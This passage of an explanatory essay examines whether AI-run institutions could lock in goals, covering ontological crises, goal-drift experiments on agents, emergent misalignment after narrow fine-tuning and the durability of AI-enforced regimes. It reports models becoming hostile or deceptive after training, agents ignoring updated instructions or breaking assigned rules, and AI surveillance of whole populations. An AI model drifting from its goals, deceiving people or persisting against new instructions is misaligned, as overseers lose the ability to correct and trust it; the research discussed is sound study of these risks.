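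*AGI and Lock-in* treats learning as an especially difficult source of value drift. An AI's goal refers to other concepts, such as "citizen", and those concepts can change as the AI learns. Engineers might be able to separate the goal from the rest of the AI's thinking so that new facts never alter it directly, but the meaning of its words would still depend on what else the AI believes. Human values don't seem to be separate in this way. They consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and a new experience can shift any of them. If AI resembles people in this respect, learning could change its goal directly.

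### Goals in a new model of the world

An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. If designers define a goal in terms of one ontology and the agent later adopts a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis.

Suppose an AI has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. Classical physics treats atoms as distinct objects with definite movements, but quantum physics does not. If the AI replaces its classical model with a quantum one, it can no longer apply the definition as written.

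People go through such crises too. An Alignment Forum entry on the *ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to revise their aims to fit a new worldview. An AI that served a religious ruler might face something similar. If it stopped believing in God, it could still pursue the goal of getting everyone to pray, but the goal of pleasing God would no longer correspond to anything in its model of the world.

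De Blanc proposed translating the old goal by matching each state in the new model with the old states it most resembles. Let U(o) be the value of an old state o, and let φ(o|s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to o. The value of the new state is then

U′(s) = Σ φ(o|s) U(o), summed over all the old states

To find the best match, a computer also looks for the reverse translation, from old states to new ones. It adjusts both translations until each model simulates the other as accurately as possible. If the agent translates its situation into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by using the new model directly. The two models should also predict the same observations.

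De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. The program divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. If the agent had wanted to stand at the old second position, the new middle would have about half the value of that position.

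The method works only for models with a limited number of states, and it requires too much computation for large models. De Blanc called it ad hoc and hoped that others would find better methods.

Even a better method might not settle what "protect the citizens" means. Before anyone could copy a mind, counting minds and counting the people born gave the same number. Suppose one resident of a city of a million makes two million copies of themselves. If every separate mind is a citizen, the government has to protect three million citizens, and two-thirds of them are copies of one person. If a person and all their copies are one citizen, it still has to protect a million, and it could delete all the copies without harming any citizen. Both translations of the goal fit everything the founders observed. A stored copy of a founder's mind could choose between them, but it would be making a decision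 the founders never made.

Designers could avoid translating the goal by defining it in terms of what the AI observes, such as the number on a thermometer. That number means the same in any ontology. De Blanc objected that an observation only stands in for what the designers care about, and that the AI may learn to manipulate it. For example, a government that wanted as many citizens as possible to report feeling safe could get those reports by threatening the citizens.

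### Drift or a response to the facts?

An AI can change its judgement without changing its goal. Suppose the AI in charge of a religious ruler's temples bans incense because it has learned that the smoke is poisonous. Only its beliefs have changed, so a stored copy of the original AI might object at first but would probably agree once it heard about the poison. If the AI had instead banned incense because it had come to see worship as a waste of money, its goal would have changed, and the stored copy would still object after learning every relevant fact.

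Cases are easiest to judge when the founders stated a value so clearly that any sensible listener would recognise the contradiction. In other cases, the institution can look for drift by using less-informed copies and changing the order of the arguments. But the original may have to study a very unfamiliar world for years before it can judge it, and this could change its goal too. If the original then agrees with the newer AI, the institution can't easily tell whether the original has understood the situation or drifted in the same direction. An argument that persuades every copy, whatever the order, may be good, or it may exploit a weakness that all the copies share.

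The answer also depends on what the founders wanted. A new moral argument could properly change the AI's judgement if they told it to do what they would want after long reflection, but the same change would be drift from its goal if they told it to preserve the opinions they already held.

Engineers have no general way to make this distinction even for current systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that an AI agent should change its priorities when new intelligence arrives but should not pursue a mistaken interpretation of its orders. According to the paper, telling the two cases apart is still an open problem, and testers have no standard criterion for goal drift.

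### Refusing to learn

An institution that can't tell whether an idea would inform or corrupt its AI could avoid the idea. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests using weak AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them away from the other AI systems. The institution could also stop investigating any philosophy or technology it didn't need, and a powerful institution could forbid everyone else from investigating them. Its values might then survive even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be allowed to do the research that could reveal the incoherence.

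Restricting knowledge to protect its goal would reduce the institution's adaptive capacity. If it refused to study how to copy minds, for example, it might not understand a rival's army of copies until the army attacked. The restriction could therefore lead back to the rigidity trap.

An institution that wants to keep its AI's goal unchanged might need to avoid only a few topics. Finnveden and colleagues think purely technological progress is unlikely to cause value drift, so the institution might restrict moral philosophy and leave engineering alone. Its AI can design a better dam without deciding what makes a life good. But some philosophers believe there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover. If they are right, institutions that investigated freely might all end up with similar values, and only those that refused to investigate could keep different ones.

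The harm from refusing to study certain subjects depends on how many the institution avoids and whether it needs them later. Suppose responding to a new threat requires knowledge of ten subjects. If the institution avoids one subject in a hundred, chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of having studied all ten. If it avoids one in ten, the chance is 35%. An institution would not choose at random, and it can probably deflect an asteroid without any moral philosophy. But a technology for copying minds raises moral questions as soon as anyone uses it, so the institution could not separate the technology from moral philosophy.

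Screening out topics from training data may not be enough either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1 with harmful tendencies wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it harmful. The effect seems to require both models to start from the same or a very similar original, but copies of one model in an AI-run institution would meet that condition.

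A less drastic precaution is to give new information to a few copies first, test whether their goals have changed, and then decide whether to share it with the rest. The institution would keep most of the benefit of learning, provided its tests could detect such changes.

### Goal drift over long tasks

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI agents keep to a goal under pressure. They put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund and instructed each at the start either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. They then gave the models news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change.

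The drift score compares each model's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If a model puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. When the instruction only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced drift. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

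A temporary goal could also start to replace the real one. In some runs, the models had to pursue profit for a while so that they could later reduce emissions, or the reverse. The longer they spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted from the real one afterwards.

Newer models are much better at keeping to a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with models released in 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted from the profit goal in 30 steps, although the older GPT-4o mini did.

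The newer models were less reliable when they took over from a model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, then gave its full record to each newer model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reason at length before they act resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a longer test that included a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. The models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, where the task was simpler.

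Inherited drift could weaken an institution that relies on resets. A fresh copy of an AI has not drifted, but it may have to read its predecessors' records to continue their work, and those records could lead it to repeat their mistakes.

Some models had the opposite problem. When Menon and colleagues replaced the opening instruction partway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. They were following the record of past actions instead of the current instruction. A ruler who wants a permanent goal might find this persistence useful, but it would preserve a mistaken goal just as well.

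Agents also drift more readily in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule to follow over twelve tasks and put arguments against it in code comments. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly kept rules that protected privacy or security, but more often broke rules that conflicted with those values. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini's violations rose from 0% of runs to 100% by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1 instead drifted away from privacy.

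The agents seemed to return to values they had acquired in training. If a ruler had put the regime's terminal goal into that training, this tendency could protect the goal against an official's bad orders. An enemy could also exploit the tendency by inventing a security problem to make the AI ignore a legitimate order.

In a team of agents, one member's task can displace the team's goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an answer-checking agent that could prevent its team from finishing by accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. An AI ministry with a narrow target could obstruct a government in the same way, even if its instructions never changed.

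### When narrow training changes broad values

Unlike an instruction, further training changes the model itself. In a paper in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% when the researchers used the newer GPT-4.1.

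Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. They therefore suspect that the model learns from the intention the examples seem to show. An institution could shift its AI's values while teaching it a technical skill, even if it followed every rule about dangerous philosophy.

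Changing when or how fast the model learns does not seem to prevent this. Betley and colleagues doubt that engineers could solve the problem by stopping the training early. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly taught the narrow task equally well while doing less damage elsewhere.

Controlling what happens inside the model has worked better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the broad change to a small, persona-like component of the model's internal activity that existed before the training. Blocking this component throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but editing the model after training did not remove the tendency. An institution might therefore be able to teach its AI a skill safely, but it would have to know what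 to block before training began.

Newer models may also be less susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on thirteen narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. Their score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway from 20% to 100%.

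| Model | Average score | Score for deception | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 |
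| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

The two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least on average, but Gemma-4-31B still became much more deceptive. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed less than the others because of its unusual design. The training method could adjust the parts that combine information from different words in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

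### Keeping old learning while acquiring new

The loss of coherent answers in six of the models is an example of an older problem. Learning a new skill can damage an old one because a neural network uses many of the same connections for both. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a network that had learned to add one to a number forgot how as it learned to add two. Engineers can protect the connections that matter most for old skills, but this makes the network less able to learn new ones. The two newest models kept nearly all their coherence, which suggests that this conflict has become less severe, at least for brief training on a narrow task.

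Instead of retraining a model, an institution could give it new facts in written notes. The model's goals and skills would stay the same, but it might not use the notes properly. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that had an updated fact available and still acted on the old one. An AI general that made this mistake might read that a neighbour had signed a peace treaty and still leave the army on that neighbour's border.

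### When AI holds people's values in place

An AI that keeps to old values may also slow changes in its users' values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each person's values move toward the set that would serve them best in current conditions, toward their neighbours' values and toward the assistant's record of what they valued in the past.

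The strength of the assistant's pull is α, which the three call "alignment strength", although it measures the AI's influence on its user and not whether the AI has the goals its designers intended. The assistant updates its record at a rate λ, and people learn from their surroundings at a rate w. If conditions change at a steady speed and neighbours have no influence, a person's values eventually trail behind the best ones by

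(α + λ)/(λw)

steps of change. With w at its usual value of 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

The researchers also changed the best values suddenly and measured how long people took to regain 90% of their earlier well-being. A stronger pull delayed recovery, but much less when the assistant learned quickly. After an extreme change, people with strongly influential assistants remained stuck and kept using the assistants, which still agreed with them.

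The simulation assumes that new conditions determine which values are best. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if society became more cruel, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect them. The model also has no births or deaths, so it can't show what happens over generations. A ruler who wanted to preserve a religion might choose a strong pull and slow learning. People in the simulation suffer because their values directly determine how well they cope. If they could keep their values and change only their methods, the delay might do much less harm.

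### Testing for drift in later AI

An institution that wanted its AI to keep learning would depend on tests to detect drift, and if it were meant to last a million years, those tests would have to detect very rare failures. Menon and colleagues ran most of their fund experiments ten times. A model that never drifts in ten runs could still plausibly drift as often as one run in four. To show with similar confidence that drift happens in fewer than one run in a million, researchers would need about three million runs without a failure. An institution with many copies of its AI could do that many runs, but the result would apply only to situations like the ones it had tested.

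Experiments on current models show that AI can depart from a goal even when its hardware works perfectly, but not that every design must do so. Companies build today's models to follow new instructions from millions of users, whereas an institution could choose a design for its stability and spend decades studying it. The models that resisted pressure in 2026 may likewise be a poor guide to much more capable AI, which would encounter ideas that no tester had thought of and might be better at hiding a change in its goals.

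Menon and colleagues also warn that resistance to goal drift can be dangerous. An agent that stays on its goal can carry out a harmful plan for longer than one that loses track of its goal, and it may be harder to correct.

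## Would a regime without rivals still need to adapt?

An AI that keeps to an old plan does harm only if something has changed since the plan was made. Most rulers could not prevent such changes. The Tokugawa shogunate could limit foreigners' access to Japan, but it could not stop them from building steamships. An institution that ruled the whole world could stop such developments anywhere. It might protect its goals by preventing change, and would then have much less to adapt to.

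| Source of change | How a dominant institution might remove it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Absorb or disarm them | Breakaway settlements in space; alien civilisations |
| New technology | Forbid research, or continue until nothing major is left to invent | Technology developed in secret |
| Natural disasters | Keep copies of everything in many places, with energy that does not depend on sunlight | Slow loss of resources; dangers nobody has studied |
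| Internal opposition | Watch the population and use loyal AI as police and soldiers | Factions among the rulers; disloyal AI |
| Generational turnover | Give power to AI that does not age | Value drift in the AI |

### The case for stopping change

A world government would face no threat from other countries. Foreign states have ended many regimes that were meant to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire after about a century. Other countries can also weaken a regime by example. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

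A regime without rivals could still face rebellion from its own subjects, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could afford to assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to a human brain's, or $88,000 a year to watch one person around the clock. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued for twenty years, the yearly cost would fall to about $2,400 at the slower rate and $1 at the faster one, although current chips are approaching physical limits. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the regime would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

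Natural disasters seem a smaller threat. Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century that one causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI could survive on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and biological diseases could not infect it.

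That leaves new technology, which can help rivals and also change what people value. Farming, for example, brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. An institution could forbid further research. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. Rulers who don't mind giving up economic growth and technological progress can avoid most of the new situations that might change their values.

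The institution could instead keep inventing until it reached technological maturity, the point at which all major technologies exist. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that technology would then stop upsetting the political order, and that upheavals would become rarer before that, as fewer inventions remained. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot.

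Stagnation avoids the upheavals that further inventions would cause, but leaves the institution with only the tools it had when it stopped. It might never learn to leave Earth, for example, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes. An institution that aims for technological maturity will have better tools, but it has to survive all the inventions along the way. It may also struggle to tell when it has reached maturity, since a long period without discoveries could just mean that its researchers have been looking in the wrong places.

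### Winning dominance first

No regime has ruled the world, and *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the risk, notes that no totalitarian state has come close. A regime would have to become dominant before it could stop change, probably while technology was changing faster than ever.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what this would mean for governments, they imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. A country that expected a rival to pull ahead permanently might attack while it still could. During this period of rapid progress, a regime that could not change its weapons, alliances and plans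 quickly would probably lose.

The same speed could help the leader. In a toy example, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two economies on the same accelerating path, with size e^(t²) at time t, but with one a single unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. A small lead could therefore grow into dominance even if the follower made no mistakes.

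Hanson is sceptical that one power will take over in this way. He points out in Overcoming Bias that it is easy to imagine many immortal AI systems competing indefinitely. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also doubt that early leads last. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. When an owner hoards a resource, high prices encourage others to invent substitutes.

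However, Standard Oil operated under a government that could break it up, and did. A dominant institution would have no government above it and could forbid the substitutes. The example is therefore better evidence that a leading company or country may fail to win dominance than that a dominant institution would lose it.

### Slow and unfamiliar dangers

Even without rivals, a regime could face a slowly changing world. If it used up a hundred-thousandth of its supply of some mineral each year, it would run out after 100,000 years. Over a million years, it would also face several ice ages. To last that long without new methods, it would need to know from the start how to recycle nearly everything and cope with every climate it would meet.

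Even a regime that has stopped inventing needs to know what is going wrong. Goldstein and Salib argue that much of the information an economy needs is knowledge that people can't easily describe and reveal only when they choose among goods at various prices. If so, better computers would help a central planner analyse information but not obtain it. A dominant institution could keep markets to obtain this information, but markets also encourage innovation and create new fortunes, which a regime seeking stagnation would want to prevent.

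Another danger, Hanson suggests in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, is that stronger governance could let a society function with much less competition. Competition between societies has helped remove customs that work badly, so the society's culture could then drift further into dysfunction. A world government would have no neighbour whose success could reveal its mistakes. Its unused defences might also decay, as protected parts do in living things.

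Finnveden and colleagues could reply that an institution can stop inventing and still measure its mineral reserves, practise against simulated attacks and use a large stock of existing tools. These measures would probably deal with foreseen dangers. An unprecedented danger might require new research, and the regime would then have to decide whether the danger was worse than the risk the research posed to its goals.

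### Rivals from within

Removing foreign enemies may not make a regime safe. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), the archaeologist Tim Kohler says that droughts and other outside shocks are often "just triggers", whose effect depends on what is happening inside a society.

Two models show how a powerful state could break up from within. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the model, a state conquers land until rivals, deserts or the difficulty of supplying its army stop it, but its warrior class keeps growing. Once the warriors in any region reach 85% of the number that region can support, the state splits into two factions that fight a civil war. A regime that already ruled the world would have no new land to give its warriors.

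Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, modelled factions that choose between accepting the status quo and a damaging rebellion. They found that a state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power, because once enough political inequality has built up, a little discontent can cause a sudden collapse. They had no precise historical data to test this, so they checked how sensitive the result was to the model's assumptions.

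An army of AI systems would not necessarily multiply like Bennett's warriors or want a larger share of the spoils, so neither model would apply to it if it stayed loyal. But the people who controlled it could still split into factions, and some of the systems could become disloyal. The institution might also prefer an older kind of AI because its goals were more stable. The institution would then have to stop everyone, including its own engineers, from building better AI.

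Settlements in space would be harder to supervise. A question sent across the Milky Way could take about 100,000 years to arrive, so distant settlements could not ask a central authority how to interpret the institution's goal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest staying within a few neighbouring solar systems, or giving each expedition a stable copy of the goal and a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements with other settlements.

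These copies would have to be extremely reliable. If each of 1,000 settlements had a 0.1% chance of abandoning the goal, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would keep it would be only 37%. One disloyal settlement might do little harm if solar systems are much easier to defend than to attack, which MacAskill considers plausible. But the same advantage would protect that settlement, so the institution might never be able to retake it.

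Alien civilisations could also become rivals. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to have to compete with them in roughly a billion years, so he thinks permanent rule is unrealistic. A regime could still last many millions of years before then.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need to solve all these problems at once. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", its leaders would use 10 years in power to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. They might start with ordinary policing and develop more loyal AI later.

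If pₖ is the risk that they lose power during stage k, their chance of surviving n stages is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The table compares three cases, all with a 10% risk in the first ten years. This is a reasonable starting point for an autocracy, because a constant risk of 10% per decade gives a median of 66 years, close to the median of about 69 years that *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* gives for a full autocracy to become a democracy.

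| Time in power | 10% risk every ten years | 10% risk in every stage | Risk halves in each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years (3 stages) | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 1,270 years (7 stages) | about 1 in 650,000 | 48% | 81% |
| 10,230 years (10 stages) | almost 0 | 35% | 81% |
| 1.3 million years (17 stages) | almost 0 | 17% | 81% |
| Forever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

When every stage carries a 10% risk, the yearly risk roughly halves from one stage to the next, because each stage is twice as long. The leaders become safer over time but are still certain to lose power eventually. If the risk per stage instead halves each time, the risks are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%, so the chance of ever losing power can't exceed 20%, however many stages follow.

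Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the general relationship. If λ(t) is the risk per year at time t, the chance of lasting until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫ λ(t) dt), taken from 0 to T

A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if this integral stays below a fixed limit. If the yearly risk eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, the integral grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero, whereas the integral stays bounded if the risk falls in proportion to 1/t². The last two columns of the table use these two rates.

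The faster rate is very demanding. In the last column, the yearly risk falls by about three-quarters with each stage. By the eighth stage, which begins after 1,270 years, it is about 1 in 1.6 million. That is lower than Ord's estimate for natural disasters, equivalent to 1 in a million per year. An AI-run institution might be safer from disasters than people are, but its risk from every other cause would also have to keep falling.

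Any risk that the institution could not reduce would eventually end it. Suppose it faced a constant extra risk of 1 in a million per year, on top of the risks in the last column. Its chance of lasting a million years would fall from 81% to about 30%, and its chance of lasting five million years would be about 0.5%. The institution could not last forever, but it could still rule for longer than our species has existed.

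### Does the risk fall?

The main dispute is therefore whether a regime's risk would keep falling, and fall fast enough. Finnveden and colleagues expect an institution to learn from experience how to make its AI more stable, so later periods could be safer. But a commenter on MacAskill's post *Bootstrapping to viatopia* pointed out that the argument seems to hold the rulers' motives constant. The leaders could stay in power for a million years and still abandon their original goal.

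Past states offer little evidence that risk falls with age. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that across hundreds of premodern states, the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people could explain the rise. An earlier study of 42 empires, described in Resilience, found the same risk at every age. *Cliophysics*, an analysis of political stability in Africa, found that some countries' risk fell, stayed level for a while, and then rose again.

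Even if older regimes were safer on average, this would not show that regimes become safer as they age, because, as Ord explains, the fragile ones may disappear first. Suppose half of all regimes have a 10% risk of falling in each decade and the other half have a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.5% at first. After 200 years, 87% of the survivors belong to the safer group and the average risk is 2.2%, but no regime has become safer. MacAskill's argument requires the leaders to reduce their own risk.

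None of the states that Scheffer and colleagues studied had AI or ruled the whole world, so their history is a weak guide to a dominant institution. It does suggest that a regime doesn't become safer merely by staying in power longer. According to the University of Exeter, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but they "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Whether those societies changed only their methods or also their goals would matter to a ruler who wanted to preserve a terminal goal.
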